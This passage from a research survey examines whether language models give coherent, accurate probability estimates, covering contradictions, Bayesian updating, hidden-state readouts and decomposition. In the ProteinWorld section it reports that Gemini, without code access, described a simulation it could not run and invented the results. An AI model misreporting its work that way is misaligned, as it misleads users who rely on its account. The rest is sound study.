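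| Nvidia's shares fall below a certain price / below a lower price | 80% / 90% | 70% / 80% | 30% / 60% |
| An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 people / its death toll reaches four figures | 3% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |

When models answered related questions in separate chats, their estimates contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When a model answered the questions in one chat, with its earlier answers visible, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma, and also fell markedly for Qwen.

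The rates for separate chats overstate the problem, because Filbry and colleagues count any difference, however small. At the temperature they used, a model might give slightly different answers even to the same question asked twice. One of the rewordings also changes the meaning, since a court can temporarily "block" a rule without "striking it down". But gaps of 20 or 30 points, like some of those in the table, are too large to dismiss as noise.

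The improvement in a shared chat is also easy to overrate. Once a model has written that a Democrat has a 50% chance, it only has to subtract from 100 to answer the opposite question. This makes the second answer agree with the first without making the first more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar measured how large the contradictions were in estimates from 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chances of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate chat. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that, on average, gpt-oss-120b's answers could have been made coherent by changing each probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral's would have needed changes of up to about 20 points.

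Asking gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user's gut feeling was 70% were among the most harmful. Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

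Taking more samples doesn't reliably remove contradictions either. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error fell as the number of samples grew, but rewording affected the confidence scores more. The paper also warns that models can look consistent simply because nearly all their scores are close to 100%. In 31% of cases, a method that produced a wider range of scores broke the rule about one statement implying another.

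### One model, two readouts

The amount of contradiction also depends on how researchers read the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, a September 2026 audit, Li, He and Li used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply.

The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when Li and colleagues used next-token probabilities, and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. The next-token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, and the stated ones to 1.05. Judged by its next-token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

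Stated probabilities may look more coherent partly because they are coarse. Answers of 5% and 95% made up 70% of the total, and a pair with one of each sums to exactly 100%, whether or not 95% is a sensible estimate. When the model contradicted itself, it was often by a lot, though only 12% of the stated pairs missed by more than 0.1, compared with two-thirds of the next-token pairs.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.064 on opposites, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. A pull towards 50% would push the sum above 1, because three probabilities that sum to 1 average one third. Qwen's next-token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71, so the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found doesn't hold for every model and readout.

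The audit covered only one general language model, and others may do better. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposites summed to almost exactly 1. Probabilities that researchers read from a model's hidden states can also be close to coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used this method to estimate probabilities for single and conditional statements in 12 open models. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but making them so typically required an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

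### Updating by Bayes' rule

A coherent model must also update its probabilities consistently when it receives new evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this with two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal, and the researchers compare its probabilities with those implied by its own estimates of what the answers would be for each animal. In ProteinWorld, the model tries to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gives the prior for each protein and the probability of every possible result, so Bayes' rule determines one correct answer.

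Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen3.6-35B and two sizes of Gemma 4) did badly at both games. By the end, each gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 and both Gemma models were almost exactly right on the simple version of ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player on that version, and its answers in 20 Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

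The table shows two small examples, each with four proteins that start out equally likely. In the first, the result is about 29 times as probable for protein 1 as for protein 3 and practically impossible for the others, so protein 1 should have a probability of 29/30, or 96.7%.

| Problem | Model and tools | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | Protein 3 | Protein 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 64.3% | 0% | 35.7% | 0% |
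| Simple | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Simple | *Correct answer* | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 10.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 84.7% |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning, told not to simulate | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning and code | 37.2% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 26.6% |
| Hard | *Correct answer* | 36.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 26.1% |

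The hard problem has no exact formula, so the practical solution is to simulate many random cases on a computer. Without access to code, Gemini described a simulation it couldn't run and made up the results. When told not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. This mistake is especially serious because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to code, Gemini wrote and ran a correct simulation, and its answers across all the hard problems were close to the ideal player's.

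Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM, an earlier program for 20 Questions that uses a model only for small judgments and combines them outside the model. With current reasoning models, BED-LLM was no longer consistently better than letting the model do the whole task.

### Do fewer contradictions mean better forecasts?

If coherence predicted accuracy, researchers could compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. For each check, they correlated the size of a forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini's contradictions were at least as large as giving an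 event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
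| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the check on opposites gave conflicting results on the two. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found the same link in newer models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings for coherence and accuracy. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so the accuracy ranking is uncertain.

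Making a model more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate, even if coherence and accuracy are strongly correlated across models. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's contradictory forecasts with coherent ones. This reduced contradictions of the kind they corrected, but did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy.

A contradiction between two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. This correction improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

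Moving to the nearest coherent set never increases the total squared error across the related forecasts. In the second case, the total falls from 0.04 to 0.025. But the lower total doesn't help someone who only wanted to know the chance of winning by at least 1%.

Yuan and colleagues looked for a better correction by using the reasoning behind each forecast. A GPT-5.1 system with web search forecast ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, together with related questions written by another model. They then trained a small Qwen model to read all the related forecasts and their reasoning and revise each number. The table compares this with other methods, where a negative change is an improvement:

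| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between options |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to repair the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of its advantage came from the information in that reasoning. Averaging ten forecasts, without trying to make them coherent, achieved about 70% of the improvement.

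### Exact arithmetic with the wrong inputs

Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with suitable tools could already carry out complex belief updates in scientific research. Their results support this for problems where the probabilities are given, as in ProteinWorld. A scientist or doctor usually has to estimate those probabilities first. In 20 Questions, the model makes its own estimates, but the comparison only checks whether it uses them consistently, not whether they are accurate.

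Bayes' rule carries any error in the prior into the answer. In the earlier example of the tired 45-year-old woman, the same reasoning gave a 15% chance of diabetes from a base rate of 8% and a 33% chance from a base rate of 20%. Both calculations are coherent, and a longer chain of reasoning or a Python program would not show which base rate was right without better information.

More evidence can correct a bad prior, but only if the model estimates the strength of that evidence correctly. Suppose a patient starts with a 1% chance of a disease and has five independent symptoms, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The correct probability is about 7%. If a model estimates that each symptom triples the odds, it will arrive at 71% even if its arithmetic is exact, and every further symptom will increase its overestimate of the odds.

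## Whether models know more than they say

A model that gives a poor estimate may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information and fail to use it. There are four main explanations, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the information | Rewording the question or adding reasoning does not help |
| It learned the information but does not retrieve it | A different prompt, more context or written reasoning brings out the right answer |
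| It does not combine the parts | It answers smaller questions well but gets the whole wrong |
| The answer is distorted when the model puts it into a number | Another readout, or a simple correction, gives a much better estimate |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same answer. The census results of Cruz and colleagues fit the last one, since models ranked people well by income but gave poor percentages. The next section covers the third explanation.

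### What the training text leaves out

Text is a biased sample of the world because people write about what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites an example from Gordon and Van Durme: motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news stories mention plane crashes far more often. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this "reporting bias" makes likely events too rare in text and unlikely ones too common.

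Suppose one disease is 100 times as common as another, but people write about each case of the rarer disease 50 times as often. A model that relied on the number of mentions would estimate that the first disease is only twice as common.

Text also contains published rates, so models don't have to rely on counting mentions. Model size also seems to help. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that large models such as GPT-3 were significantly better than smaller ones at naming the typical colours of objects, which people rarely mention.

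But published rates cover only a tiny fraction of possible groups. A survey that records 20 characteristics with four categories each has 72,960 possible groups that combine three characteristics and almost 16 million that combine five. With 10,000 respondents, the average group that combines five would contain about ten people. A model has to estimate the unpublished rates from how the characteristics are related.

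### Stored facts that models fail to recall

When models get published facts wrong, it is often because they fail to recall something they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning, they failed to answer ordinary questions about roughly 25% to 34% of them.

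Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions about it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled without it, and at most 20% of those that were not stored.

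If failed recall is the main problem, reasoning should therefore improve estimates. Hobor and colleagues tested models on obscure averages and shares and found that more reasoning had no consistent effect on error. This fits with the models having no stored figure to recall.

### Numbers lost on the way out

Smaller models can also lose numerical information between processing a question and answering it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one written in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time. A simple classifier that used the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes while processing text, was right 94% to 99% of the time.

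Both numbers were in the prompt, so this was not a failure of memory. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the example in the prompt. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly, so the problem may be much smaller in stronger models.

A readout from a model's hidden states shows that the model has information that its answer leaves out only if the readout is more accurate than the answer. Otherwise, the readout may reveal only what the answer would. The readouts in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), for example, predicted the number a model was about to write when continuing a series of data.

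### Estimating county and company statistics

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England paper, reports the most direct test on real statistics. The data covered 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 US-listed companies. The regional statistics included population, income, unemployment and life expectancy, and the company statistics included total assets, market value and profitability. The main models were Llama 3.2 1B, Phi-3-mini and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.

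The prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The model's continuation gave its stated answer. For the other readout, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token. In Llama 3 8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, and they used the list from the 25th of the model's 32 layers. They estimated each statistic as a weighted sum:

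estimate = b₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The weights come from places whose true values are known. With 50 known values and 4,096 weights, countless sets of weights would fit the known values perfectly, and most would be useless for new places. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (true value − estimate)² + λ × Σ bⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

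Suppose there is only one hidden number, h, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for three counties whose unemployment rates are 3%, 4% and 5%. The fitted rule is 4 + h without a penalty and 4 + 0.5h with λ = 2. For a new county with h = 3, the penalty lowers the estimate from 7% to 5.5%. Shrinking the slope this way helps when part of the pattern in the known values is due to chance.

Buckmann and colleagues tested the weights on places they had not used for fitting, and never put counties from the same state in both groups. The table shows rank correlations with the true values for Llama 3 8B, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation:

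| Statistic | Stated answer | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| County income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days late | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Company total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Company costs relative to revenue | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Company share price relative to book value | 0.39 | 0.28 |

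The readout helped most with less common statistics. Across the county and company data, its rank correlation averaged 0.16 higher than the stated answers' for both the 8B and 70B models. With only 50 known values, it outperformed the stated answers on nearly all the statistics.

Reasoning helped less than the linear readout did. Qwen QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did not consistently beat the ordinary model it was built from, although it did much better on the three county statistics where that model was worst. It typically wrote 1,767 tokens per answer instead of 8, but the linear readout still beat it on most statistics.

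Rank correlation measures only how well the estimates are ordered. A readout that doubled every county's unemployment rate would still score 1, so these results don't show how many percentage points or dollars closer the readout's estimates were. The readout learned from known values and the stated answers did not, but using those values to raise, lower or stretch all the stated answers would leave their ranking unchanged, so such a correction can't explain the gain. The gain must come from information about individual places that the stated answers lacked.

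Buckmann and colleagues measured error in a related task, filling in missing values in a table of statistics. For US counties, adding 25 numbers summarizing the model's hidden states to the known statistics cut the average error by 14%.

### Estimates without known values

A user may have no known values of the statistic they want, and so no data to fit a readout on. For this case, Buckmann and colleagues first tried fitting the readout on other statistics for the same places, or on the same statistic in other countries. Both methods did worse on average than the models' stated answers, so a readout fitted for one statistic can't simply be reused for another.

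They then trained a small neural network to predict the model's stated answers for the target from the true values of the other statistics. The network's estimates had a rank correlation 0.072 higher, on average, than the stated answers. This can work because many errors in the stated answers are erratic. If a model states 2% for one county and 6% for several very similar ones, a fitted rule will pull the first estimate towards the others. It can't correct an error that all the stated answers share, such as every rate being half its true value.

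Another version needs known values only for larger areas, which would be useful for statistics that governments publish only by state. The researchers fitted a readout on US states and applied it to counties, where it was more accurate than the models' stated answers on most statistics. On German data, however, giving each district its region's value often worked well too, and population estimates from Llama models were worse than random.

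### Stored values or new predictions

A linear readout can predict a statistic accurately even if the model never learned it. The hidden state for a county may reflect that it is rural, poor and in the South. A regression can then use 50 known values to learn how such features relate to late mortgage payments, and predict the values for other counties. In that case, the features come from the model, but their connection to late payments comes from the regression.

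Some of the results suggest that models know more than they say. For companies, a prompt with just the company's name worked as well on most measures as a prompt about the statistic, so the readout did not depend on the model preparing an answer. For regions, naming the statistic helped, which suggests that the hidden state held some information specific to the question. But the readout did not reproduce exact values, even for population, which the model often stated exactly.

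One useful control is to fit the same regression on something much simpler than a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this for the locations of places using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each word. A regression on the average of the vectors for the words in a place's name explained about half of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with 88% for Llama 2 7B's hidden states. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries explained 79%. Barenholtz also cites earlier work that predicted the population and GDP of countries and cities from word vectors.

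Success also depended on having known values from the same region. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every readout did worse than guessing that continent's average coordinates. Buckmann and colleagues kept whole US states out of the fitting, which is a tougher test than leaving out random counties, but all the counties are still in one country.

If hidden states predicted the statistic no better than word vectors and ordinary public data, there would be no reason to think the model had stored it. Even if they predicted it better, they might only contain richer features. A sharper test would use exceptions. Suppose the known features of two counties are identical and suggest 4% unemployment in both, but a factory closure has raised the rate to 9% in one. A readout of a stored value should give 9% for that county, while a prediction from general features should give about 4%. Buckmann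 and colleagues report no such test, so their results show that hidden states are useful for estimation, but not that the models had stored the answers.

### Hidden knowledge of facts

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and measure the share of pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses the model's internal computations ranks significantly more pairs correctly than any method based on its output probabilities.

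One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B had two correct answers to rank, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", did so in five. A linear classifier on the hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

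The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the classifier scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based method, equivalent to raising the share of pairs ranked correctly from 50% to 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

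This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing among 1,000 sampled answers with the classifier raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%.

The gap may also be smaller on other tasks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from premises. The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, though half the conclusions did not follow. The probability it assigned to "yes" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier using its hidden states. Requiring a higher probability to count an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8B model, the ranking figures were 98% and 99%.

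A threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving a threshold doesn't change how answers are ranked. But the logic test shows that a model's output probabilities can contain nearly all the information that a hidden-state readout finds. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted whether the conclusions were correct about as well as hidden states did, or better.

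A signal of correctness is also not always specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used either a model's own hidden states or another model's to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Its own states were clearly better predictors only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling a strong association, so a false but familiar association can look just like a true one.

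We can infer little about statistics from the 40% figure. A model may recognise a fact such as an author's name from a sentence it has read, but most narrow groups have no published figure to recognise. A percentage can also be nearly right, while a name is either right or wrong, so a model that ranks 12% above 40% as an estimate may still be unable to tell 12% from 15%.

### Recovering probabilities from the rules of probability

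A readout can also use the rules of probability instead of known values. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this on 1,728 dice questions and their opposites, such as the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else. They trained a neural network to compress Gemma 2 9B's hidden state for each question into ten numbers and rebuild the hidden state from those numbers. They also trained it to produce the hidden state for the opposite question when they flipped the sign of the first number, z.

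They then treated z as log odds, apart from a scaling factor:

P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

If z is −1.61, the probability is 1/6, and flipping the sign gives 5/6. Two values of z that differ only in sign therefore give probabilities that sum to 1. Reversing every sign would fit the rule equally well, so the rule alone can't determine which end of the scale means "likely", but one known answer would be enough to determine it.

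On 480 new questions, the recovered probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for the model's stated probabilities. The recovered probabilities were not more accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.101, against 0.093 for the stated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum made them at least as coherent as the recovered ones.

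An ordinary linear readout fitted to the true probabilities was almost perfect on the questions used for fitting but useless on new ones, where its estimates had a correlation of −0.13 with the truth. By contrast, putting both questions in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering made its stated probabilities more coherent and more accurate.

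## Building an estimate from smaller questions

Decomposition means answering a question by estimating its parts and combining them by a stated rule. It can help when a model estimates the parts well but combines them badly, because someone else can do the combining. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) gives the example of estimating how many people in Nigeria own laptops. One way is to multiply Nigeria's population by the share of people who own a laptop. That share can itself be a weighted average of separate estimates for each occupation. Decomposition differs from asking for several estimates of the whole quantity, which did not reliably help in Jhang's tests.

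Breaking a question into smaller ones should help when the model can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, or when errors in the parts partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the rule for combining the parts.

### Errors in products and sums

When an estimate is the product of several quantities, their errors multiply. Suppose the estimate of each quantity is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product of k quantities is typically off by a factor of 1.5^√k. If the errors all go in the same direction, it is typically off by a factor of 1.5^k.

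| Factors in the chain | Typical error, independent errors | Error if all point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 10 | 3.6 times | 58 times |

Splitting a question into three such factors therefore helps only if the direct guess is typically off by more than a factor of two, even in the favourable case where the factors' errors partly cancel. A model that pulls small probabilities towards 50% overestimates all of them, so the errors compound. If it estimates three 10% chances at 17% each, their product is almost five times too high.

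Weighted averages are less sensitive to errors in the individual estimates. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and the estimate for each is typically off by 8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by 8/√4 = 4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is typically off by 7.7 points, so splitting the question into four barely reduces the error. Zou and Liu found correlations at least that high between repeated answers to the same question. Errors about different groups may be less correlated, but a model that underestimates the value for one group could easily do so for all of them.

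### The macro fallacy

The best evidence for decomposition comes from Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. They repeatedly split a population in two, producing a tree of increasingly narrow groups. They describe each group to a model and ask for an estimate. Then they combine the answers using the law of total probability, weighting each group by its share of the population. The total should be the same at every level of the tree.

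Here is an invented example with two groups, for the share of adults who live alone:

| | Share of adults | True share living alone | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| Both groups added up | | 17% | 16.5% |
| Direct question about all adults | | 17% | 10% |

The sum is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 36 = 16.5%, which is half a point from the true value, while the direct answer is off by 7 points. The sum is this close partly by luck, because the model's estimate is too low for younger adults and too high for older ones, and these errors offset each other. But the direct answer also seems to leave out older adults.

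Wolf and colleagues found that totals were widely inconsistent across subjects and frontier models. With persona prompting, in which a model answers as a person of a given description, totals built from narrower groups were often closer to human data than the direct answer for the whole population. They call this pattern the macro fallacy. It persisted when they changed the tree or the estimation task, and a different style of prompting recovered part of the gain. They conclude that models contain relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it when answering about the whole population.

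At least some of the gain may come from errors that cancel out when the group estimates are combined. Suppose that group A makes up 60% of the population and group B the other 40%, and that a policy has the support of 70% of A and 40% of B. Total support is then 58%. If a model always gives the most common answer, its answer for the whole population is "favour", which counts as 100% support. Its answers for the separate groups are "favour" for A and "oppose" for B, which combine to give 60%. This total is only 2 points too high, although the group estimates are off by 30 and 40 points, so the model can come close to the true total by identifying only which side each group leans towards.

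Earlier work makes this plausible. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration from the 2020 American National Election Studies. It divided the population by sex, then also by race, education and religion, and found significant inconsistencies between the answers at different levels. The models also under-represented minority opinions, which the paper attributes to a preference for the most common answer. A useful check would be to flatten the direct answer until it is as spread out as the sum. If the sum were still closer to the human data, the model's knowledge of subgroups would be the better explanation.

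An overall estimate can also be accurate when the estimates for its parts are wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model that matches a population's 50/50 split exactly but reverses the answers of both subgroups. If one group splits 80/20 and the other 20/80, the model would give 20/80 for the first and 80/20 for the second, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted either group's figure.

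### When the evidence is already in the prompt

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found no general advantage for decomposition in seven recent models. The prompts contained invented records, so the models had to reason from what they read instead of recalling facts. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

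0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Across all problems of this kind, a model's own sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the sum and the direct answer differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, so it mattered little which one was used.

Other models sometimes gave sums and direct answers that were far apart, and which one was better depended on the model. When they were far apart, the sum was closer to the correct value 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. A large gap was still a useful warning, because direct answers then had two to five times as much error, measured in log odds, as when the gap was small.

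The contrast with the macro fallacy probably comes from what the prompt contains. When it contains all the evidence, a model that reasons before answering can break the question into smaller ones itself. A question about a whole population doesn't list the subgroups, so the model may leave them out of its reasoning.

Even when the prompt contains all the information needed, a model can occasionally fail to combine parts it has right. In one problem, DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked what share of 300 batteries would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly. It gave every part correctly, and together the parts imply 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, the share among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly.

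### Fitting one joint distribution

Xia and colleagues let the model choose its own parts. For the price of an Airbnb with at least two beds in Newark, New Jersey, their method works as follows:

1. The model lists up to four relevant variables, such as price, rating, number of beds and location, with possible values for each.
2. It picks pairs of variables that affect each other and decides which to condition on, for example price given the number of beds.
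3. In separate prompts, it states the probabilities for each variable alone and for each chosen pair. It also answers the original question.
4. An optimiser looks for a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values, that comes as close as possible to all these numbers.

The optimiser minimises

w × Σ (stated probability − fitted probability)² − H

where H is the entropy of the joint distribution and w sets how much the stated numbers count. The entropy term favours evenly spread distributions wherever the stated numbers leave a choice.

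Suppose a model estimates that half of all listings have two or more beds, and that 30% of those and 10% of the rest cost over $150. These estimates imply that 20% of all listings cost over $150, but the model's direct estimate is 30%. If the four numbers count equally and the entropy term is negligible, the optimiser lowers the direct estimate to about 23.5% and raises the two conditional percentages to about 33% and 13%. It adjusts all four numbers because there is no information about which one is wrong.

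The test used GPT-4o-mini and questions with known answers from Airbnb listings, the American Time Use Survey and the World Values Survey. For comparison, Xia and colleagues asked the model directly many times, with reasoning, and averaged the answers, so that both methods used a similar number of calls. The table shows the share of probability that would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution:

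| Questions | Direct answers, averaged | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time use, general | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb, general | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| Time use, activities only | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Airbnb, prices only | 0.175 | 0.180 |

The extra steps made almost no difference. Xia and colleagues think this was because their questions were too easy, since the direct answers were already fairly good. The design also limited how far the two methods could differ, because the optimiser had to fit the direct answer along with the other numbers, and the direct answer often had a lot of influence.

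They removed that number for further tests. Swapping some of the model's variables for random ones from the same dataset did not significantly change the error, and neither did reversing which variable in a pair to condition on. The model's choice of parts was therefore not obviously better than chance. Replacing its stated probabilities with the true ones reduced the error to zero, as it should.

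### Brainstormed factors and coarse judgments

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced BIRD, which needs even less precise numbers from the model. One of their examples is deciding whether to build a charging station at a given location.

1. The model writes ten sentences about situations that would favour each outcome, then condenses them into factors, such as how easy the site is to reach, with possible values for each.
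2. Software draws 128 random combinations of these values. For each, the model picks one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the software converts into percentages from 0% to 100%.
3. An optimiser finds a probability for each factor value, so that together they reproduce the model's judgments as closely as possible.
4. For a particular site, the model decides which factor values the description implies. The software averages over all the values of any factor that the description leaves open.

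If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the values that apply, the formula that combines them is

P = Πpⱼ / (Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ))

Probabilities of 75%, 75% and 40% have odds of 3, 3 and 2/3. Multiplying the odds gives 6, or a probability of 86%.

The main test used 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. Human judges decided which condition favoured it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. Each method then had to give probabilities that put the pair in the same order. The score is F1, a measure of correct classification on which 1 is perfect:

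| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| GPT-4, stated probabilities after reasoning | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, stated probabilities | 0.303 |
| GPT-4, choosing between the two conditions side by side | 0.540 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, every factor value set to 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.568 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 70B, fitted probabilities | 0.588 |

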